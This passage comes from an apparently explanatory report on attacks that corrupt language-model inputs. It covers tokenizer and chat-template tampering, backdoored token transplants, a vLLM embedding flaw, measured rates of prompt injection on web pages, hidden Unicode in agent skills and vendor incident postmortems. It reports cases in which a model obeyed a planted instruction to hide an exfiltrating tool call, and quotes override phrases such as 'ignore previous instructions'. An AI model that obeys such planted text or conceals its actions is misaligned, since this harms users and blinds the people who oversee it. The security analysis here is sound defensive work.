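The vocabulary also turns the model's answers back into text. If someone changes row 4 of the earlier toy vocabulary from "deny" to "allow", a model that correctly produces 4, 6, 7 will appear to have answered "allow all users".

HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, applied this to agents in May 2026. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes three demonstrations, each of which changed one entry in the vocabulary of Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, without changing the weights.

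In one attack, the model output the token for a harmless command that lists files, but the tokenizer converted it into a command that deletes a file of secrets. In another, the tokenizer redirected every web address the model wrote through a server the researchers controlled. The last attack altered the punctuation mark that ends a list of tool calls, which are the instructions an agent uses to run other programs. Each time the model made a legitimate call, the tokenizer added a second one. In a test environment with realistic passwords and access keys, the extra call sent them to the researchers' server. The server's reply included an instruction not to mention the extra call, and the model followed it.

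Most of this is corrupted output, but in an agent it soon becomes corrupted input, because the altered text and its results go back into the conversation. After the file deletion, the model's reply reported success and named the deletion command, although the model had selected the token for a file-listing command. An attentive user could have noticed that.

The substitution is a table lookup, so it happens every time the model produces the edited token. The concealment is less certain because it depends on the model following a planted instruction, and HiddenLayer doesn't report how often that works. It also doesn't report how often the edits would show up in ordinary answers. The punctuation marks that end tool calls are common in code, so a programmer might well find the extra text in the first program the model writes.

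HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the problem, so independent evidence matters. NVIDIA researchers describe the same weakness on the output side, and anyone can verify the principle by editing a vocabulary file. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, a post for the consultancy ControlPlane, supports HiddenLayer's conclusions but only describes HiddenLayer's own experiments. Nobody outside HiddenLayer appears to have published a replication of the tool-call demonstration.

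*Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak* (Culafi, 2026) reports that the attack affects only people who run a model from their own copy of the files, not those who use a model hosted by Hugging Face. Customers of closed services such as ChatGPT don't handle the tokenizer file either, so an attacker would have to get inside the company. Hugging Face did not respond to Dark Reading's request for comment, according to Culafi.

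### Instructions in the chat template

A chat template allows more selective tampering than a vocabulary, because it is a small program that can react to what the user writes. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested templates that add a hidden instruction only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, using 18 models and four programs for running them. When the phrase was present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and in a separate test the models gave out an attacker-chosen web address more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, performance did not measurably change.

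The researchers also ran 3,868 trials with agents, in which altered templates took over the agents' use of tools. None of the defences that came with the two benchmarks stopped these attacks. The results are better evidence than HiddenLayer's demonstrations for the claim that a text file in the package can control a model's behaviour, because they are rates measured across many models. They also suggest that an operator who tests a model before deploying it would find nothing wrong unless the tests happened to include the phrase.

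### Moving a vocabulary into another model

Developers sometimes transplant tokens from one open-weight model into another, often to merge the two. Each token that the recipient lacks needs a new embedding, which popular tools calculate without any training. They work out how to build the donor's embedding for that token by adding and subtracting the embeddings of tokens that both models have, then combine the recipient's embeddings for those shared tokens in the same way.

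The recipe can produce very different results in the two models. Suppose they share tokens A and B, and the recipe for a new token is A minus B.

| Model | Token A | Token B | New token (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Recipient | (0.2, 1.0) | (−0.8, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.9) |

A model chooses its next token by giving every token a score. It multiplies the token's numbers by the matching numbers in the model's current internal state and adds the results. If the state is (1, 1), the new token scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 in the donor and 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the recipient. If the best ordinary token scores 1, only the recipient will choose the new token.

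In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed tokens to behave this way. Their attacker can add one token and its embedding to the donor but change nothing else in it, and has no access to the recipient or the transplant software. Both models are public, so the attacker can do the calculations in advance, but has to guess which recipient a developer will use.

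The researchers tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, with 256 prompts from each of three collections. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers to one of the collections, while the donor produced it in no more than 5% of its answers to any of them. They also tested a single 2-billion-parameter donor with 13 recipients, designing a separate token for each. On eight recipients, the token appeared in more than 99% of answers on average, while the donor's own rate never exceeded 3% in any of the 13 tests.

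The attacker chooses what text the token prints. In the examples, one recipient model repeated the token endlessly, another inserted an insult into its working on a mathematics problem, and a third attached a hidden tag to its answers. These effects are annoying or embarrassing, and Liu and colleagues did not try to bypass refusals or control an agent.

Some recipients worked poorly even after a clean transplant. In the pair where the attack made the output collapse into repetition, a clean transplant had already reduced the coherence of the recipient's answers from 0.999 to 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer might have abandoned the result anyway. But the researchers also found six pairs in which the recipient worked almost normally after a clean transplant, and after the attack the designed token appeared in at least 85% of its answers to one of the collections.

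Liu and colleagues tested whether further training removes the token. They used LoRA, a training method that takes little compute, on two recipient models with about half a billion parameters each. The token mostly disappeared from answers to prompts that resembled the training data, but it still appeared more than 87% of the time when the models continued encyclopedia text, which was unlike that data. Much larger models may behave differently.

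### The flaw in vLLM

The earlier embedding experiments assumed that an attacker could write vectors directly into a model. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, allows this by letting users send vectors in place of text, as its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains. NVIDIA's own serving software includes the same feature, and NVIDIA lists legitimate reasons to use it. For example, a company may prefer not to send confidential prompts as readable text, or may want to store the embeddings of prompts it uses often.

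In November 2025, a vulnerability in this feature became public as CVE-2025-62164. MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1, and the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

The flaw concerned embeddings in a compact format, which lists only the nonzero entries and their positions. vLLM expanded the list into a full grid without checking that every position was inside the grid. In a grid with 12 cells, for example, an entry for cell 40 would overwrite memory that the server was using for something else. This could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it.

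Any user who could send requests to the interface could exploit the flaw, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the interface as unauthenticated, although the severity score on the same page is calculated for an attacker with some privileges. The risk depends on whether the operator has opened the server to the internet or only to its own staff.

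Version 0.11.1 removed the immediate danger by disabling the feature by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) notes that this did not fix the cause, so operators who enabled the feature could still suffer crashes until version 0.13.0 added the missing check.

The feature still had problems after that. From a test release of version 0.20.2 until 0.26.0, two embeddings arriving at the same time could interfere with the new check and let a malformed one through. NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux project's security tracker, rates this later flaw 6.3. OSV (2026) describes another flaw, in versions from 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0, that let an authorised user crash a server running a certain kind of model. vLLM still has the feature off by default, and its documentation recommends enabling it only for trusted users.

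On November 24, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's record. The later advisories on related flaws don't mention attacks either. This is mildly reassuring, but attacks could go unreported because an operator whose server crashed might blame an ordinary bug.

The flaw shows that software companies use has an interface for embeddings, and that some versions accepted embeddings from users by default. The malformed data caused the damage while the server was unpacking it, before the model computed anything, so the flaw isn't evidence that anyone has steered a model through that interface.

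The new checks also wouldn't stop the embedding attacks from the laboratory, because they test whether the positions in the data are valid, and an altered embedding that defeats refusals is still valid data. On a server with the feature enabled, a user could presumably send one and get a harmful answer, but this would affect only that user's session. The memory flaw is more urgent for an operator because a crash affects everyone on the server.

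Developers can also misuse the feature by accident. In one of vLLM's two interfaces, the caller must include the chat template's markers in the embeddings, while the other adds the markers itself. A developer who switches from the first to the second without removing the markers from the embeddings will apply the template twice, and vLLM warns that the model will receive an incorrect input.

### What corruption adds to the access an attacker already has

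Most of these findings are open to an obvious objection. Tampering with a tokenizer, a template or the code that handles embeddings requires control of the model's package, and anyone with that control could do something both worse and simpler. If this is right, corrupted inputs add very little to the danger.

An attacker does need control of the model file, but getting it may not be difficult. Breaking into Microsoft's account and editing Phi-4 would be hard, whereas anybody can publish an altered copy under another name and try to get people to download it. In 2026, a fake version of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers are suspected of inflating the figure.

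The attacker could do something worse if the victim is willing to run the attacker's code. The fake OpenAI package told people to start a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. A victim who runs such a script, or loads a malicious pickle file, gives the attacker control of the computer, and the attacker then doesn't need to alter any inputs. Someone who uses only safetensors files and doesn't allow Python code from the package is much harder to attack in this way. The attacker could still retrain the weights to make the model misbehave, which may be worse than editing the vocabulary but is certainly not simpler.

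The objection does not apply to the vocabulary transplant. Only the new tokens move from the donor to the recipient, so changes to the rest of the donor's weights would be useless to the attacker. The transplant puts the designed token into a model whose package the attacker never touched.

An attacker may be able to alter tool calls without the package. Many developers reach commercial models through routers, intermediary services that pass requests to different providers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 428 routers, nine of which inserted malicious code into tool calls. The result is much the same as in HiddenLayer's demonstration, but this attack also works with closed models, and the attacker only has to offer a cheap or free service.

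What attackers have done on Hugging Face so far mostly supports the objection. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined the templates in about 156,000 GGUF packages in January 2026 and found nothing malicious. In November, Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious packages. Two of them had ordinary spyware hidden at the end of the file. The attackers had also changed the template so that the model would begin its answers with a command that unpacks the spyware, in the hope that users would run it. They used the corrupted input to deliver conventional malware, so attackers do not always have to choose between corruption and "something worse".

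黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed all five by November 29. The two scans weren't designed to find edited vocabularies, so they can't show whether anyone has used HiddenLayer's method.

The best reply to the objection is that an edited text file may go unnoticed where a virus would not. Hugging Face checks pickle files with a tool that looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. An edited vocabulary contains no functions for such a tool to find. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's director of security research told Culafi that there was no free public scanner for this kind of tampering. Reading the file is not a realistic alternative. The tokenizer file under rootfs in *tool-call-verifier*, an ordinary Hugging Face package, is 3.58 megabytes. The site labels it "Safe" but does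 not display it because of its size.

This advantage is limited because scanners also miss malicious code. Two malicious pickle packages seem to have stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months before researchers reported them. A changed entry will also show up when the file is compared with the original publisher's copy, if that is available, which is the idea behind signatures and hash checks.

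The other part of the reply is that the tampering can outlast changes to the model. Developers who fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) normally keep its tokenizer, and NVIDIA notes that one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models. Divyanshu argues that an edited vocabulary would therefore spread to all of them. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how developers work, and HiddenLayer reports no test of it. Liu and colleagues did test fine-tuning, but on a planted embedding rather than an edited vocabulary.

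The reply is much weaker for the embedding attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, which need altered code in the package. In the second study, when a user's request matches an entry in a prepared list, the code applies the change listed there. Such code can't pass as a harmless text file. It runs only if the victim has agreed to trust code from the package, which also exposes them to ordinary malware. The prepared changes were also tuned to one set of weights, so fine-tuning might stop them working, though neither study tested this.

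It is also unclear whom these attacks would hurt. When a user asks for something harmful, the altered embeddings make the model answer. People who want such answers can already download models retrained not to refuse, and Düzgün's attackers used "uncensored" models as bait for them. The more plausible victim is a company that builds a public chatbot on the tampered package without knowing that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. An attacker who wanted that outcome could instead publish a retrained model, which would have no suspicious code for a scanner to find.

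## Records of attacks and accidents in deployed systems

Thousands of public web pages contain instructions addressed to AI models, and most of these instructions are invisible to human readers. But the three research teams that published large studies of such pages in 2026 did not observe any deployed product following the instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several accidents in their own services, and none of the explanations describes a corrupted input.

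### How researchers searched the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most informative count of prompt injections on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it, and reviewed the matches in groups of similar ones. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine instructions to a machine. The false matches included tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection.

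The search found genuine instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. The true rate is higher, because the search missed instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, and in images.

The researchers then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue servers by scanning internet addresses. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The extra cases help show what such instructions look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common the instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched.

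These numbers overstate how many people write such instructions. 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. One of them, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts (separately named servers), with about one page on each. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, use a page header called X-LLM. The two groups are probably the same hosts, and a single operator or program may be responsible for all of them.

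The instructions often stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction then. But this sample overrepresents long-lived instructions, because it includes only pages that still had one in October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone.

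Google's own study, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Its researchers searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for familiar phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They report that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

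That increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 would both be 32%. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If one snapshot had 2 billion pages and a later one had 3 billion, the number of cases would grow by half even if the web hadn't changed.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead used the company's own telemetry. It identified 22 techniques for writing or hiding instructions and described 12 cases in detail. Its report gives percentages but no sample size, and a few of the percentages differ between the text and the charts. The report also doesn't explain how pages entered the telemetry. A company that looks for malicious websites will probably find a larger share of malicious instructions than a general archive contains.

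| Study | Where it looked | Number of cases | Evidence that a system obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 | 81 of 5,200 laboratory runs; no deployed product |
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots | Not given | None |
| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry | Not given; 12 described | None |

### Who writes the instructions, and why

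Website owners usually write the instructions themselves. Khodayari and colleagues attribute 78.4% of the instructions to site operators, 20.1% to people who supply content to a platform (such as employers who post job advertisements), and only 1.4% to comments and similar contributions by users. Outsiders who plant instructions on somebody else's page are therefore the exception, at least on the open web. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where strangers' posts make up most of the content.

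Many site owners want to keep AI systems away. Khodayari and colleagues classified 8,894 instructions as attempts to disrupt the AI reading them, mostly by ordering it to produce random numbers or other rubbish. Some instructions fell into several categories. The researchers found 4,093 meant to protect personal data or copyright, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. They also counted 1,521 attempts to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 to extract secrets.

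Some instructions to AI systems on web pages are meant to help. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and Unit 42 opens its own article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands reproduced in it.

The cases in Unit 42's telemetry were more hostile overall. The most common aim was still to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of cases aimed to destroy data. One page tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tried to make it buy running shoes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar findings by Forcepoint, another security company, including complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money.

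Google found commands to delete every file on a user's machine, but considered them unlikely to work and thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites suggested organised tooling. The templates could also match because people copied a well-known phrase, which would explain much of the repetition in the larger study too.

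### Hidden text and plain instructions

In most of the cases that Khodayari and colleagues collected, a person looking at the page can't see the text, so the input's form is corrupted whether or not its content is malicious.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In headers, comments, metadata or other parts that browsers don't display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In the page itself, but classed as not visible | 2,703 | 17.6% |
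| In the page itself and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone or unreachable when the researchers checked | 1,669 | 10.8% |

Most of the first row consists of HTTP headers, short lines that a server sends ahead of the page and that browsers use but don't show. An instruction in a header called X-AI is no more hidden from people than any other header. It resembles the long-standing files that website owners use to specify what search engines may visit, and it may not be an attempt to deceive anybody. A model receives the instruction only if the software passes the headers on, and a tool that extracts the text of a page doesn't need to do that.

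The second row may include text that people can see. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a guideline for comfortable reading. Mid-grey letters on white can fall just below that ratio and still be legible. They also counted text positioned outside the visible part of the window, and it isn't clear how they treated text that a reader could reach by scrolling. Other instructions were clearly hidden, including 1,358 in letters no more than one pixel high.

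This may partly explain why Unit 42 found so much more visible text. In its telemetry, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view. Of the 12 cases it described in detail, two used visible text, both in page footers. Few people look there, and a test based on the visible window could class that text as hidden. The other ten used page styling, metadata or scripts.

Tampering with the characters themselves is much rarer. Unit 42 also sorted the instructions by how they were written to get past a model's safeguards. Ordinary persuasion, such as claiming to be an administrator, made up 85.2%. Four other named methods, among them instructions in several languages and commands split into pieces, made up 12.7%. All other methods, including invisible characters and look-alike letters, made up the remaining 2% or so.

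The exception is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Some were in zero-size text or in white letters on a white background. Others had invisible characters between the letters, Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones, or a control character that reverses the text's direction. The author had labelled the attempts in the page's code with names such as "Layer 1".

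Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI advertisement review, but says later in the same article that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. The page is good evidence that somebody outside a laboratory has tried corrupted characters for profit, but not that the characters worked.

Hiding an instruction on a web page, like hiding text in a picture, matters mainly when a person also checks the page. A human moderator who saw "approve this advertisement" on the scam page would have rejected it, but nobody watches the screen when an agent browses alone. In most of these cases, the main danger is therefore the instruction itself rather than its concealment.

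The low figure for corrupted characters may be an undercount. Google, like Khodayari and colleagues, found candidates by searching for exact or nearly exact phrases. An invisible character inside "ignore" would defeat such a search, just as one inside "deny" defeated the toy filter. Their counts therefore can't show how common this kind of corruption is. Unit 42 evidently detected some cases, but it doesn't explain its detection method well enough to show how many it missed.

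### Whether the instructions worked

Only Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions they had found to see whether models obey them. They took 100 different instructions, each in its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four versions: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response including headers, and a simplified snapshot of the displayed page. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 runs.

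The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones, which followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by warning about the page and then switching to German.

How often the models obeyed depended more on the version of the page than on the size of the model. They obeyed 3.9% of the time on plain text, compared with 1.1% for HTML and for snapshots, and 0.2% for full responses. Part of the gap arises because long pages exceeded some models' length limits, causing errors in 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the full-response runs. But excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to 1.4%.

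Khodayari and colleagues attribute the rest to the styling lost when a page is converted from HTML to plain text. HTML includes the styling that makes a sentence invisible, which a model can treat as a sign that something is wrong. Plain text keeps the sentence without the styling, so the model processes it as an ordinary part of the article. If this is right, a common preprocessing step makes hidden instructions more effective even when no attacker has tampered with that step.

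The 3.9% figure may understate the success rate of instructions that reach the model. Plain text doesn't include headers or comments, and the researchers don't say that they excluded instructions placed there. If the sample contained any, those runs could not have succeeded.

If 8 pages in a million contain a planted instruction and a model obeys 3.9% of them, an agent that reads random pages will obey roughly one planted instruction for every 3 million pages. Most of those instructions would ask for something like random numbers. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers will try to plant instructions where agents are likely to go. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to background risk on the web, but a poor guide to the risk from an attacker with a specific target.

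The experiment also tested the models only on writing summaries, where mentioning random numbers does little harm. An agent with access to email or payments could do a lot of harm, but the models had no such tools, so the results can't show whether an instruction to send money would have led to a payment.

### Invisible characters in agent skills

Agents also read files that users install on purpose, such as skills. A skill is a package of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with programs attached. People download skills from public collections, much as they download software extensions.

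*Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows how to hide instructions in a real skill published by OpenAI. The hidden text uses Unicode tag characters, which correspond one for one to ordinary English letters and punctuation but normally don't appear on screen. Someone could read the whole file before installing the skill and find nothing wrong.

This is a clearer case of corrupted form than a web page with tiny text, because the user has approved a document that differs from the one the agent receives. The agent may also treat a skill as instructions from its user, whereas a web page is only material to work on. The attack still works only if the model can decode the characters, an ability that *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested in the laboratory. The post's author also built a basic scanner to catch such text. A program can find these characters easily, since each has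 its own code point and they have few legitimate uses in a text file.

The post describes a demonstration, so it doesn't show that attackers use invisible characters in skills. But Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that in February 2026 a group called OpenSourceMalware documented the first coordinated campaign of malicious skills, with more than 30 aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw, two AI agents. Many of the skills relied heavily on prompt injection, though Snyk's account of the campaign doesn't mention invisible characters. Attackers may not need invisible characters if people install skills without reading them.

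### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Four faults in production services have detailed public explanations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. A short note from OpenAI explains the fourth, which made ChatGPT produce nonsense on February 20, 2024.

| Fault | What went wrong | What the company reported |
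|---|---|---|
| Claude, from August 5, 2025 | The service sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers |
| Claude, from August 25, 2025 | A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unlikely tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Claude, from late August 2025 | A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Worse answers |
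| ChatGPT, February 20, 2024 | Calculations on some graphics processors gave wrong results | Word sequences that made no sense |

The last three faults occurred after the model had received its input, in the steps that calculate or choose the next token. The routing fault occurred earlier and sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, but Anthropic doesn't say that it altered the text of any request.

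The compiler bug shows how small such an error can be at the start. Claude is too large for one chip, so the most likely tokens have to be identified across several chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, the 16-bit format Anthropic used rounds them to the same value, so a step using the rounded values can rank the tokens differently from one using the 32-bit values. When this happened, the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether.

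In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code and removed a workaround it had added in December 2024, believing it had fixed the cause of the original bug. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens occasionally returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Both companies reported a loss of quality but did not mention a loss of safety. In laboratory tests, Lin and colleagues found that an extra space could stop a model from opening its answer with a refusal, and that the model would then often comply. A fault that deletes the most likely first word of an answer could presumably do the same. Anthropic doesn't give refusal rates for the affected period and says its evaluations failed to detect the problems users were reporting, so it is unknown whether refusals became less frequent.

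Input faults may be less likely to be noticed than faults that put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. A faulty chat template might only make answers slightly worse or refusals less frequent, and people who benefit from fewer refusals have no reason to complain. The vLLM and Hugging Face teams clearly expect some developers to apply a template twice or use the wrong control tokens, because their documentation warns about these mistakes. But the warnings aren't records of incidents, and they don't show how many services have made the mistakes or for how long.

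### Why missing reports are weak evidence

Google, Unit 42, and Khodayari and colleagues report no malicious use of altered embeddings or image scaling, but their methods were very unlikely to find any. A web page can't contain an embedding, so an attack using one would take place inside a company's server or a downloaded package. An image-scaling attack could be on a web page, but the two Common Crawl studies searched only text, so they would have missed the method that Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2025.

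An operator would have to keep unusual records to detect these attacks. Someone investigating an image-scaling attack needs the smaller image that the model received, but a log of uploads contains only the original. For altered embeddings, the investigator needs the vectors, which take up much more space than text. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a 1,000-token prompt takes up about 8 megabytes as vectors and about 4 kilobytes as text. An operator who handles millions of requests therefore has a reason not to store the vectors.

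Good records are less useful when engineers can't freely read them. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported, and this slowed its investigation of the routing fault. The fault began on August 5, but the company didn't start to fix it until September 4. At its worst, it affected 16% of requests to one model, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that month had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. An attack on a single user would produce few complaints, so it would be much harder to find.

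The lack of published reports is still some evidence about how common successful attacks are. Suppose each successful attack has a 1% chance of being noticed, correctly diagnosed and published, independently of the others. The 1% is invented, but seems a fair guess for an attack that leaves no trace in ordinary logs. After 50 attacks, the chance that nobody has published a report is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After 500, it is less than 1%. The lack of reports would then be decent evidence against a large campaign, but almost none against occasional attacks on chosen targets.

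## Surveys of practitioners and analyses of cost

Surveys of practitioners can help show how many systems an attacker could reach, which incident reports can't. In one 2023 survey, about a third of AI practitioners let outsiders submit inputs to their models, and very few let outsiders inspect the model as well. Whether an attacker would use that access depends largely on cost. According to two analyses of cost, most attackers have easier options than calculating a change to an input, and most companies have cheaper protections than a specially hardened model. Both arguments are fairly convincing for computed changes, but much less so for corruption that takes little effort, such as inserting an invisible character.

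### The access that companies allowed in 2023

Grosse and colleagues ran their anonymous 43-question survey from April to July 2023. Only 4.1% of the 271 participants, about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model, as a white-box attack requires. For black-box attacks, which don't require inspecting the model, the figure was 34.6%, or about 94 people.

The researchers advertised on social media, wrote to people they knew and recruited in online groups for AI practitioners, including one about security. They did not send the questionnaire to anyone who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe companies that develop or train models, and leave out many that build products on someone else's model.

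Most of the models were also unlike today's assistants. Just over half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers, whereas a single token's embedding in Llama 2 7B has 4,096. By the earlier derivation, coordinated changes have about 10 times the effect of random ones on an input of 100 numbers, and 64 times the effect on that one embedding. Attacks that rely on many tiny changes would therefore be weaker against many of the surveyed systems.

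The percentages are out of all participants, including the 70 who did not finish the questionnaire. When asked whether outsiders could submit inputs, 39.5% said yes and 48.1% said no. Among those who answered yes or no, 45% said yes. The true figure depends on why people skipped the question, since some may not have known the answer and others may not have wanted to reveal it. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and theirs wasn't random.

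Attackers who have access may also be unable to make enough queries. Most of the black-box attacks that the researchers took from the literature needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only about 29% of participants allowed outsiders at least 100. Query limits offer less protection against attacks that need few queries or none. Zhao and colleagues, for example, made all their pictures with hidden text before sending any to the commercial models, so a query limit would not have stopped them.

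In their survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how secret each company kept its method of encoding inputs and how easily it could detect an attack. Both questions matter a great deal for corrupted inputs, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale with no useful pattern, so the researchers discarded them.

Another result suggests that the 4.1% figure understates exposure. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it, develop an attack on that copy and try it on the company's version. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites research in which attackers with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers, who knew everything about the model. Fine-tuning a third-party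 model also exposes a company to tampered tokenizers and templates if it keeps the ones that came with the model.

### How assistants and agents change exposure

A public chatbot accepts inputs from anyone and displays its answers, so a company that launches one is exposed to black-box attacks.

Agents make a bigger difference, because outsiders who can't use an agent may still be able to send it inputs. Suppose a company uses an internal agent to sort incoming email. Anyone who knows the email address can send the agent text or a picture, but the company could truthfully have answered in the 2023 survey that outsiders had no access to the model. About a quarter of participants reported no outside access to their data, models or outputs. That answer would be much weaker evidence of safety for a company that now uses agents.

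An attacker who emails an agent normally doesn't see its answer and so can't use it to improve the next attempt. In the survey, 7.4% of participants reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks that work without feedback, and agents make that research more urgent. An attacker can still practise using their own account if the company's agent runs on a model that anybody can buy access to.

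*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews research published up to April 2026. A literature review can show which attacks researchers have studied, but not what share of companies are exposed to them. Estimating that share would require surveying companies about what each agent reads, what it can do without approval, and who can query the model.

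### The case that attackers prefer simple methods

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals have little reason to use gradients to compute attacks because simpler tricks already work. The six researchers include employees of Meta and Norton, and some of their evidence comes from systems in daily use.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, which found no incident that involved gradients. It also analyses data from a security company's phishing detector, a model that identifies fake websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that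 people had known for decades. Screenshots of 100 evasive pages accompany the paper.

This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody computes attacks. The researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. A very successful computed attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the experts. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and any computed attack among them were easy to recognise, finding none would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

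Their second case is Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, often without machine learning, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. An attack that fools the final model would achieve nothing unless it also passed the other three layers. The sender also doesn't get an immediate verdict and may not know which layer blocked the message.

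For their third case, the researchers studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of computed attacks. The researchers conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of cost because it leaves out people's time. They also found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of these papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

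Records from the web since then mostly support their view, because nearly all the planted instructions researchers have found there use ordinary language. Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 after examining deployed systems with full access to them, but added that simple attacks were just as hard to defend against as sophisticated ones.

### Automated tools and open-weight models

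The argument from cost depends on current prices. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says that the calculation itself costs little, but that it is expensive to build a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Published attack code and AI systems that write software probably reduce that expense. The contest result is also less reassuring if a program can do the work that took the winners so long.

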